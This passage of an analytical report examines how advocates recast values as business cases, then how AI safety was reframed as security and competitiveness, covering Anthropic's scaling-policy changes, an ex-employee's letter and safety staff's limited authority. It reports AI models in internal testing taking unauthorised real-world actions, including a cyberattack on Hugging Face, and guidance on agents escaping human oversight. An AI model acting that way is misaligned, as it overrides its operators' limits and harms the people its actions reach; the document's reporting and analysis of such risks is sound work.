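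An applicant who reads that minority candidates bring "unique contributions" may expect to feel less belonging because colleagues might look for the contribution before the skill. Wellable, which sells workplace wellness programmes, puts the average drop in belonging at 11 per cent and the rise in worry about stereotyping at 16 per cent. These are moderate effects on what people expected to feel, and the researchers did not follow anyone into a job. In some of the experiments, a company that stated its commitment to diversity without giving a reason did best. Georgeac and Rattan recommend this approach, but an adviser who still has to persuade an institution to make the commitment has to give reasons.

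### Social capital at the World Bank

The World Bank lends governments money for development, and in the 1990s economists dominated its thinking. It also employed some anthropologists and sociologists, who worried about what its projects did to villagers and wanted poor people to have more say in them. Their Social Policy Division was part of the Environment Department, which also struggled to get economists to listen.

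In the mid-1990s these social scientists began to argue in terms of social capital, the idea that trust, shared norms and networks help people act together. The political scientist Robert Putnam had made the idea famous in 1993 with a study of Italy, where regions with a stronger tradition of clubs and associations had better regional governments. In a poor village, for example, farmers who trust one another can keep an irrigation canal clear without paying inspectors.

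The Bank's leaders already wanted growth that reduced poverty, but its economists couldn't fully explain why poverty persisted in a rich world while some East Asian economies and some ethnic diasporas had done remarkably well. The social scientists could offer social capital as part of the answer. Fine (2008) recalls in *Social Capital and Health* that the Bank was soon promoting it as the "missing link" in development. The word "capital" helped because economists already used it for machines and, in "human capital", for education, both of which a country can invest in and expect a return from.

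The staff then needed evidence that economists would trust. The Bank set up a Social Capital Initiative to define, monitor and measure social capital. Deepa Narayan and Lant Pritchett asked households in rural Tanzania which groups they belonged to and turned the answers into a score for each village. After allowing for schooling and assets, they found that households in higher-scoring villages spent more. Economists at the Bank could check such a result with familiar tools.

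The staff also thought about who should speak for social capital. Gloria Davis, who led the social policy work, pressed for an internal group on it. Andrew Steer, the director of the Environment Department, supported the idea and chaired the group. Later the staff arranged for the director of the Bank's research group to be asked to write a paper on social capital and poverty, because economists would find it harder to dismiss one of their own. By then, social capital's standing depended largely on whether it raised incomes.

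The campaign got the Bank to listen to the social scientists. The Bretton Woods Project's *Critiquing social capital* (2001) notes that the concept featured prominently in the "empowerment" sections of the Bank's flagship report on poverty. The concept also had some connection with lending. Scott Guggenheim, an anthropologist at the Bank, drew on research into village institutions when he helped design a programme that began in Indonesia in 1998. The programme gave grants to subdistricts, let villagers propose and choose the projects, and grew to cover tens of thousands of villages.

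Bebbington, Guggenheim and colleagues (2004), in *Exploring Social Capital Debates at the World Bank*, call these arguments a "battlefield of knowledge". In their view, the Bank's political economy, in which economists dominated, limited what anyone could win, but skilful staff could still win something. The poverty report is an example of both. An early draft put empowerment first, but the published version placed it after economic opportunity. Ravi Kanbur, the economist who directed the report, resigned in 2000 amid reports of pressure to put more weight on growth.

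Ben Fine, an economist in London, reports in *Social capital in wonderland* (2008) that the staff defended the concept as a way of "civilizing" the Bank's economists, and he calls this a flawed strategy. In *Social Capital*, he complains that the concept tends to neglect the state, class, power and conflict. For example, a survey of village networks can count the groups that a landless labourer belongs to, but is less likely to record who took the land. On this view, the economists added a variable to their work without giving anything up. In the words of Social Capital Research's *Economics Imperialism and Social Capital*, they "appropriated the social whilst leaving their economics".

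Fine also accuses the staff of misjudging the Bank's outside influence. The Bank pays for a lot of research, and other aid agencies follow its lead. Staff adopted a phrase to persuade economists in Washington, and the Bank then helped spread it through universities where scholars had been free to discuss power directly. Advisers who judge a compromise only by its effect on their colleagues would miss this harm.

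None of these witnesses is neutral. Guggenheim and Michael Woolcock, who both co-wrote the 2004 article, worked for the Bank. Bebbington mentions two stays there of eight to twelve months each in *Sharp knives and blunt instruments*. The group later edited a book about the episode, *The Search For Empowerment* (2006). They saw the manoeuvres up close and had reason to think them worthwhile, while Fine was defending a rival account of development. The staff clearly gained access, and the Indonesian programme suggests that some decisions changed. It is much less clear that the economists came to think differently about power, as many of the social scientists had wanted.

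### Gender equality as "smart economics"

The World Bank took a similar approach to its work on women. In 2006 it adopted a Gender Action Plan titled *Gender Equality as Smart Economics*. The Bank argued that women with schooling, land and credit earn more and raise healthier children, so a country that holds women back also slows its own growth. Finance ministers who had shown little interest in women's rights could accept this argument without changing their priorities.

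In *Fixing Women or Fixing the World?* (2012), Sylvia Chant and Caroline Sweetman criticised the business case for investing in women, asking whether institutions did so for the sake of equality or because it was a cheap way to get development. Aid agencies had already promoted women's work as a matter of efficiency in the 1980s. Austerity programmes were cutting public services at the time, and women made up for many of the cuts with unpaid care. A scheme that pays mothers to take their children to a clinic may improve the children's health but lengthen the mothers' working day, and the business case includes only the health benefit. Chant and Sweetman also complained that the approach tries to make individual women more productive without changing the laws and customs that disadvantage them.

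The Bank also kept the other argument. In its World Development Report for 2012, it called gender equality both a goal in its own right and smart economics. Critics doubt that the two reasons count equally when money is short, which depends partly on how strong the economic reason is. The economist Esther Duflo reviewed the evidence in *Women Empowerment and Economic Development* (2012) and concluded that development and women's empowerment help each other, but probably too weakly for either to keep the other going. Governments may therefore have to pursue equality for its own sake. If she is right, advocates who argue from growth alone are promising more than the evidence supports.

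### When the value stops paying

Advisers who justify a value by its returns invite colleagues to check the returns. For years American companies cited studies by the consultancy McKinsey that linked diverse executive teams to higher profits. Jeremiah Green and John Hand could not reproduce the results of four of these studies, as the conservative site Legal Insurrection reported in *Study Challenges Claim That Business Benefits From “Diversity”* (2024). The site has a political interest in the finding, but some of diversity's own advocates had made a similar point. In *Getting Serious About Diversity* (2020), Ely and Thomas quoted chief executives making the business case, then said that robust research supported none of their claims. The evidence that environmental measures pay is also mixed, and full proof "remains stubbornly out of reach", according to *The Business Case for Sustainability*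 (Schifeling, 2024).

A weak business case can survive for a long time if nobody has a reason to attack it. When American courts and politicians turned against diversity programmes, keeping them became a legal and political risk, and large companies including Walmart and Meta cut theirs back in 2024 and 2025. A manager who had accepted diversity only because it was good for business had no grounds to object, because the same argument now supported the cuts.

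Costly measures can also drop out without anyone rejecting them. An adviser who has to show a return learns to propose measures that have one. After a few years the adviser proposes only what would pay, and leaders can truthfully say that they approved most of it. Advisers who recast AI safety as security or competitiveness face the same pressure, since some precautions help with neither and only cause delay. Even a convincing business case may not bring more funding. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, has discussed why many executives believe that social responsibility pays but still do not invest more in it.

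The advocate's own aims can shift as well. A unit hires people who are good at producing the evidence leaders want, and they may care less about the original concern. Staff repeat the economic argument in memo after memo until newer colleagues have heard no other. At the World Bank, specialists who wanted villagers to have more power put much of their effort into measuring trust. Some may have kept their original aims and said little about them, and an outsider cannot tell from their published work alone whether they did. But colleagues and successors work from what advisers write down, so the effect on the institution may be much the same either way.

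### A partial gain or none

Defenders of the method reply that critics compare it with an open debate about class and power, which was not an option for the Bank's social scientists. If they had insisted on that debate instead of arguing for social capital, their colleagues would probably have ignored them, as they largely had before, and the Indonesian villagers might never have received grants that they could spend as they chose. The surveys by Mayer and colleagues give this reply some support, because moral language on its own did not work well either. Advisers who refuse to translate their concern into the institution's terms may keep to their principles without changing what the institution does.

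An adviser loses nothing by making a business case that wins approval for cheap measures, as long as the costly ones can still be proposed later. The business case becomes a problem if the adviser has also accepted that measures should be judged only by their value to the business. Similarly, an officer who has argued for years that wetlands matter because they prevent floods will struggle to defend a wetland that is nowhere near a house.

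Advisers can reduce that danger by giving both reasons from the start. In the INSEAD article, the researchers who ran the experiment with 210 professionals advise campaigners to combine the business case with the argument from responsibility, and to be open about the trade-offs between them. This is difficult because an adviser with five minutes of a minister's time will naturally use them for the argument the minister likes. A written record helps. The Bank's 2012 report called equality a goal in its own right, so the Bank's gender staff had an official text to cite when a project would help women without raising output.

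## AI safety recast as security and competitiveness

AI safety advocates have their own versions of the business case. They tell ministers that safe AI sells better and that testing it protects the country. Inside companies, they argue that a careful developer has to keep up with its rivals to influence them. These arguments have won support for safety work, but they are hard to use to defend a precaution that slows the institution down.

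### Does safety pay?

The most familiar argument is that safety speeds adoption because people avoid technology they distrust. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, used it to defend the AI Safety Institute, and the argument outlasted his administration. The research nonprofit MITRE now runs centres with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the US testing centre. MITRE's president promised that the centres' work on trustworthy AI would ensure America's "technological and marketplace dominance".

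So far, a lack of trust has not stopped many people from using AI. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 66 per cent used AI regularly, while only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. Large buyers may be more cautious than individuals. NIST lists an agreement under which the testing centre helps the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems before purchase. But the government seems to have had no settled way to measure whether AI standards promote innovation and public trust, since a 2026 NIST report only sketches how one might do so.

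The argument from national security and exports has better evidence. In September 2025 the US centre reported that AI agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Such findings help American firms sell abroad. Security concerns can also close a market, as Anthropic found with the export-control directive of June 2026.

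This argument gives officials a reason to test Chinese models and publish the results, but less reason to publish unflattering results for American ones. That may be one reason the centre stopped publishing its reports on particular systems, though officials have not explained the decision.

Advocates also warn that accidents bring a backlash, and events in the summer of 2026 tested that claim. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that models Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development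 until a federal regulator exists. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), and Anthropic also took steps to pause training.

The accidents therefore harmed the companies only a little. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, and both companies went on preparing to sell shares to the public. Fear of a backlash can also make a company less open about what went wrong. Casar (2026) complained to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had not released the logs he requested and had not fully answered most of his questions.

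The last common argument is that standards favour whoever writes them, and Anthropic's history supports part of it. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to how dangerous its models could become. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Laws in California, New York and the European Union also drew on these frameworks. A company whose practice becomes law has less to change than its rivals, though it is hard to show that this won Anthropic any customers.

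A government can want to write AI standards without wanting them to be strict. Under a single item of its remit, the US centre must secure American "dominance" of international AI standards and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Officials could do both by promoting weak standards.

### The growth side's reply

People who put growth first reply that the benefits of safety rules are uncertain, while the costs are immediate. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). In September 2026, President Trump backed industry self-regulation and promised to keep the country's lead over China (IANS, *Trump plans to rename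 AI ‘superintelligence’*, 2026).

This reply depends on how quickly AI products replace one another. If customers can switch to a better model within months, a developer that spends those months on extra testing may lose customers. American rules do not bind Chinese developers, so a rule that slows only American firms could move sales, and perhaps military advantage, to China without making the world's most dangerous systems any safer.

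Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Anthropic, which has more reason than most companies to say that safety is affordable. In a post on its revised policy, Anthropic (2026) says it introduced safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at reasonable cost. These safeguards rely on classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers. Protecting a model from theft by the most capable foreign intelligence services is much harder. According to a report Anthropic cites from the research organisation RAND, this level of security is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

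The cost of safety therefore depends heavily on the precaution, and the most expensive measures are the ones meant for the worst dangers.

### From safety to security in London and Washington

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The government promised to "unleash growth" in the title of its press release, and in the same announcement it included an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services.

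The institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the risk of people losing control of AI, although the new name might seem to leave out the last of these. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. It also gained a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and the production of child abuse images. The government said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although effects on society had been among its original subjects. The change therefore made little difference to people worried about catastrophe, but people worried about discrimination lost the institute's support.

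The US AI Safety Institute changed more. Under Biden, it worked to define the risks of AI and offer guidance on reducing them (Nextgov, *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, 2025). In August 2024 it agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. It also drafted guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, and the software industry's trade association commented on the draft (SIIA, 2024). In March 2025 *Wired* reported that new instructions to the institute's research partners no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of them.

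Three months later Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to be the industry's main point of contact in the government, to develop voluntary standards and to sign voluntary testing agreements. He also told it to evaluate foreign systems for hidden weaknesses and malign influence, and to follow international competition in AI. Its own tests were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

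The word "demonstrable" was an important limit. Testers can show that a model helps someone write an attack on a computer network, but in 2025 they could not easily show that a model would act against its operators' wishes. The list did not include loss of control or harm to particular groups through biased decisions.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In an opinion piece that July, Carvao (2025) called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie reported that an advocacy group favouring AI safeguards was more hopeful and described the change as the same core mission under a new name.

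The centre's later work gives each of them some support. Testing continued and reached more companies. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the centre had new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering tests before and after release, and had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directions. The centre also published methods for judging AI systems and for monitoring them after release.

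The purpose of the work had changed, though. In March 2026 the centre's chief of staff presented its five focus areas (NIST, 2026). Two were about getting people in America and abroad to adopt American AI, one was about tracking competition with China, and two were about deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. The centre evaluated DeepSeek's V4 model in April and later another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. The international network of safety institutes, to which both the British and American bodies belong, also dropped "safety" from its name and now describes its field as measurement, evaluation and science.

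The centre changed its name again in the autumn of 2026. Trump had said at the end of September that he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence". Federal agencies soon adopted "super intelligence", or SI, a phrase some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its remit on NIST's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word the June 2025 text, with "SI" in place of "AI".

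Researchers had long used "superintelligence" more narrowly, to mean an AI that surpasses human beings. An official who wants to warn a minister about such an AI now has to explain that the word does not refer to the software already on the minister's phone.

A concern left out of the 2025 remit returned under the new name in October 2026, when the centre, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued joint guidance for companies that train or test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits or escape human oversight. The agencies advise companies to monitor agents for unexpected activity, shut it down, and check that containment works before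 letting the agents resume. They also want companies to notify the government and share information publicly.

Safety researchers had worried about this for years, usually under the name "loss of control". Cybersecurity terms such as "incident" and "containment" made it a subject that security agencies could take up. The summer's accidents probably mattered more, because they showed that the predicted risk was real. The guidance is voluntary and deals with current agents that break out of their limits. It offers much less to people who think companies should not build far more capable systems until they know how to control them.

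ABC News reported in November that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks. In the same statement, the White House promised continued American leadership. Advisers who describe safety as part of that leadership can expect to be heard, but will find it harder to recommend anything that might reduce America's lead.

### Why a careful company wants to stay at the front

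In the companies' version of the argument, somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any single firm does, so it would be better for careful people to be among the first. A company at the frontier, meaning one whose models are among the most capable in the world, can study dangers that appear only in the strongest models. Its rivals may copy its safety practices, and governments ask for its advice because it knows what the technology can do. It also earns the money that pays for the research. A company that falls behind loses most of this, and someone else still builds the strongest models.

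Anthropic's leaders have relied on this reasoning since they founded the company. The best evidence for it is the success of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. They might have paid less attention to a firm they did not see as a competitor.

The argument's weakness is that it can also justify what a company would do for profit. Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell its shares, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. When it releases a stronger model, outsiders cannot tell whether it did so to gain influence over safety or to earn revenue, and its staff may not be sure either.

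### The pledge that Anthropic removed

In its original policy, Anthropic said it was committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If its safeguards fell behind its models, it would pause. Safety staff could point to this promise when they needed time or money, since the company could not move to the next level of capability without their work.

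The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of capability without equivalent protection. Many people outside the company still understood the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

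In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the pledge. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which one developer's restraint achieves little unless others join in. If one company paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

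In its post, Anthropic added reasons from its experience with the policy. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would be a clear signal for governments and other companies to act. But its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the tests could not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models appeared before it ended. Meanwhile Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the safeguards planned for the next levels looked too hard for one company to achieve. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

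Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on risk, along with published safety goals that it does not treat as binding. It also promised to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses the lead. If every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race against at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic says it expects.

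According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards that it could relax if other companies did not match them, but it now begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs, or if it is well ahead. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. A pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, in a way that a published report cannot.

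They came to view the change more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they saw that the old pledge discouraged honesty, because a company that must stop when its model becomes dangerous has a strong reason to conclude that the model is not yet dangerous. But the newsletter article *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reported that many people who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now thought such promises from any AI company worthless.

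In April the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit (Anthropic, 2026). That summer, after the accidents, it took steps to pause training. So the company can still act to its own disadvantage, but a safety researcher who wants a delay now has to persuade the leadership each time. Under the old pledge, the leadership would have had to explain publicly why it was not pausing.

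### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that its staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Two senior colleagues who stayed at the company publicly confirmed parts of his account. Nolan reported that one of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

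Another former employee published a fuller criticism, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, on 26 November (Zarkesh, 2026). Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team and left about three months before publishing the letter. Zarkesh describes Amodei as driven by care for the world, does not accuse the company of bad faith, and traces the trouble to that sincerity. In Zarkesh's view, people who believe that their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety that protect the lead.

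Zarkesh sees the result in how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do research that made AI more capable. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, as desirable. Zarkesh also says competition led Anthropic to drop its pause pledge and to reverse a plan to stop offering customers zero data retention, under which the company keeps no copy of what they send.

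According to the letter, this strategy sped up the race. Anthropic advanced the frontier itself and pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improvement. It also helped Chinese developers, who could train their own models on the output of Anthropic's models (distillation).

Anthropic justifies its speed partly by saying that it cannot trust others to lead, so it would have less reason to race its rivals if it thought better of them. In the letter's most original argument, Zarkesh worries that this gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI and Sam Altman, and that hawkish views of rivals and of China have already held back cooperation. Employees have a personal version of the same incentive, because people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may do harm. Zarkesh recognised the extent of this in their own thinking only after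 leaving.

The timing matters because AI companies were discussing how to "pace the frontier", or slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can catch up. OpenAI had just published figures on how well its basic models predict text, a rough measure of their strength that rivals normally guard closely. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch but allows that OpenAI may favour a method of pacing that suits it. An agreement on pacing would require the companies to trust one another's good faith, and Zarkesh fears that Anthropic would always find reasonable objections to one under which it lost its position.

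The letter is an insider's interpretation. Its claim that Anthropic sped up the race cannot be checked, because nobody knows how fast OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies would have moved without Anthropic. They had strong commercial reasons to hurry anyway. Anthropic's published reasoning offers another defence, which is that a company that stayed behind would have had less influence on the frameworks that other firms and several governments adopted. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers to safety work. The Straits Times reported that Amodei signed the July call for a coordinated slowdown, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company will not give up its lead on any terms.

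Zarkesh accepts part of the argument criticized in the letter, writing that a competitive position has real value for influencing the industry and that Anthropic is now in an extraordinary position to do good. A firm with a weak model would have little to offer in a negotiation about slowing down.

None of this removes the incentive to think badly of rivals, which matters for Anthropic's February 2026 policy. Anthropic promises to delay a model if it has strong evidence that all its competitors are being careful, and it decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough. If it takes a harsh view of OpenAI, the promise no longer requires a delay. Safety staff who want the promise to constrain the company could ask it to say in advance what evidence about its rivals it would accept, and to let outsiders judge whether that evidence exists.

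## How safety staff in AI companies get things done with little authority

Few safety requests reach a chief executive. A researcher who wants three more days to test a model usually has to persuade a product manager with a launch date to meet. The manager may agree that the test is worth doing and still refuse because the schedule has no room for it.

A request from safety staff takes time, computing power and paperwork. The manager can see these demands at once, while the benefit is avoiding an accident that might never have happened. Many requests therefore succeed or fail on how much they demand, before anyone debates their merits. A test that adds two weeks to the schedule needs a senior sponsor, but one that runs overnight without anybody's help may hardly need permission.

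### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former AI ethics staff at technology companies. Colleagues were generally friendly to these staff but seldom gave them time or money. One interviewee recalled the usual reply as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious criticism meant redoing work just before the deadline. Product managers also controlled the budgets, so ethics staff sometimes had to ask a team to pay for an examination of its own product.

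Companies made decisions based on a few main metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics was hard to express as a number. One intern's job was to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, but he never saw evidence concrete enough to do so. When ethics staff gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers wanted to know whether 80 or 85 per cent was good enough, and often nobody could tell them.

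Frequent reorganisations made matters worse, because staff without authority depend on people who know and trust them. The same intern had three bosses in three months. With each change, staff could also lose knowledge of what colleagues had already tried.

Without a procedure for raising problems, anyone who did so took a personal risk. Managers judged staff on the headline figures, so holding up a launch could damage a career. One man who had started his company's ethics work left because he expected to have to deliver bad news with no protection. The researchers found that the strain was greatest for staff from marginalised backgrounds, who often felt most obliged to speak up.

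Some staff still got results. One woman, whom the researchers call Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. A colleague found out which team members the others listened to and made sure they were there when he presented his findings. Others made their tools as easy to use as possible. But success varied from team to team. The researchers contacted ten product managers at large technology firms, and only one of the six who replied knew of a responsible-AI team at their company.

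The researchers approached more than 150 people. Many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually free to speak.

### What later studies add

Companies have since built more procedure around this work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. In the early studies, individual enthusiasts did much of the fairness testing, often after a public scandal. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialist posts, oversight boards and regular testing. At some companies, good documentation counts towards staff performance targets, which partly solves the problem of metrics.

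Companies' priorities have changed much less. In more than 120 of the 161 studies, researchers found that companies ranked responsible-AI work below other AI development, and staff were still saying so in 2024 and 2025. Staff worked to product teams' timetables, which often left time only for superficial checks, and some feared that their work was turning into box-ticking. Those at start-ups had the least time. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, though their conclusion is unfavourable to the industry. Most of the research they reviewed relies on interviews, and much of it concerns fairness, explainability and documentation. Teams that test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities may have either more or less influence than these staff.

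Better tools for responsible AI don't help if colleagues think the subject has nothing to do with them. In the study *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers set out to improve one technology organisation's templates, checklists and audits for responsible AI, but found that staff resistance was a more pressing problem than the quality of the tools. They studied only one organisation, but Ali and colleagues found a similar attitude in a director they interviewed. He had never consulted his company's fairness team and said that such issues "rarely surface" there, although academics had publicly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias several times.

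Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, studied red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. They interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or worked closely with those who did. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software. By then a serious flaw could mean rebuilding the product, so finding one made testers unpopular. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the defenders should win. When testers of a weather-forecasting system found they could pause its sensors, their leaders ordered them to stop.

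Legal rules did not always help. An engineer at an e-commerce platform told Ren and colleagues that his company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst. The sample was small and from one country, so it cannot show how common this attitude is, but pressure on people who test late also appears in the American interviews.

### Ten people in a careless company

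In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research asked what safety staff could do in a rushed and careless company. He imagined ten employees who worry that a powerful AI could act against its developers' intentions. Their leaders occasionally talk about AI risk but do not take this danger seriously. The ten have few allies and cannot block a launch. They can only make it easier for the company "to let them do their thing than to fire them".

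Their measures therefore have to use few resources. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the group having 3 per cent of the company's computing power. The measures must also make very little work for anyone else, because colleagues will remove whatever slows them down. The ten can still do something complicated if they handle the complications themselves. Shlegeris assumes a company like many start-ups, where people can mostly go ahead and do what they want to do.

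Shlegeris concludes that "ten is much better than zero". The first few people make the most difference, because without them nobody would attempt even the easy measures. He thinks an extra safety researcher would add less at Anthropic, where many people would already try to take reasonable precautions. For the same reason, he usually advises people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff. He also expects far more concerned people outside such a company than inside, so outsiders could do expensive research and the ten would only have to put it to use. The 1,300 signatures on the July 2026 letter suggest that the leading companies employ many more than ten concerned people, but signing a letter takes less commitment than doing the work.

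In the comments on the essay, one critic wrote that Shlegeris far overestimates the influence and resources safety staff would have. Another, drawing on experience at Google, argued that almost every useful measure changes someone else's work, because safety staff have to pester colleagues even for basic information and a small change to a large company's software can break something else. A defender replied that Google's systems are more complicated than most. The critic granted that some measures might add only a little work, especially if they also produced something the company wanted.

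The defender and the critic also disagreed about the 3 per cent budget. Ten people in a company with 1,000 researchers are 1 per cent of the research staff. The defender thought they could get more than that share because many of their requests would be obviously reasonable. The critic put the figure at about 0.3 per cent because leaders would consider the group's work less useful than other research. But the critic also thought useful safety work was possible with 0.3 per cent, so the argument depends less on the size of the budget than on whether there are enough measures that colleagues will tolerate.

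Other readers feared that a company might learn to stop hiring people who worry about such risks, or move its most important work to a small trusted group. One doubted that ten safety researchers chosen at random would achieve much. Someone who shared Shlegeris's general view agreed that some of the ten would need political skill that is rare in the field.

Nobody has tested the argument directly. The interviews by Ali and colleagues support Shlegeris's view that product teams will accept help that takes them little effort. They also suggest that the critics are partly right, because staff often wanted changes to the product, which took the product team's time even if getting the advice took little effort.

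### OpenAI's promise of computing power

One of those critics compared the 3 per cent with the 20 per cent of computing power that OpenAI had promised to provide over four years to a much stronger group, its Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on about half a dozen sources to describe how the team went without most of it. The team's computing power came from the company's ordinary budget, which leaders reassess every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the rejections, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

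Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. One source said it might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the total in the fourth year. The promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would amount to a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI had given the team 5 per cent of the 2023 amount each year while the company's total capacity doubled annually, the team's share of the total would have fallen from 5 per cent in the first year to about 0.6 per cent in the fourth. On the most generous reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its promise, but a team that needs computing power for its research cannot wait that long.

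The team also lost its sponsor, Sutskever. As a board member, he voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and he never returned to work after Altman got his job back. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power worsened after this, while another said the team had struggled from the start. According to the sources, nobody else on the team had the standing to win arguments about computing power. In December 2023 the team published research on using a weaker AI to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

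Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever left, and wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind." OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its remaining members. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its wider research. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and promised rigorous testing of models in development. Such testing fits a launch schedule much better than research on AI that doesn't exist yet.

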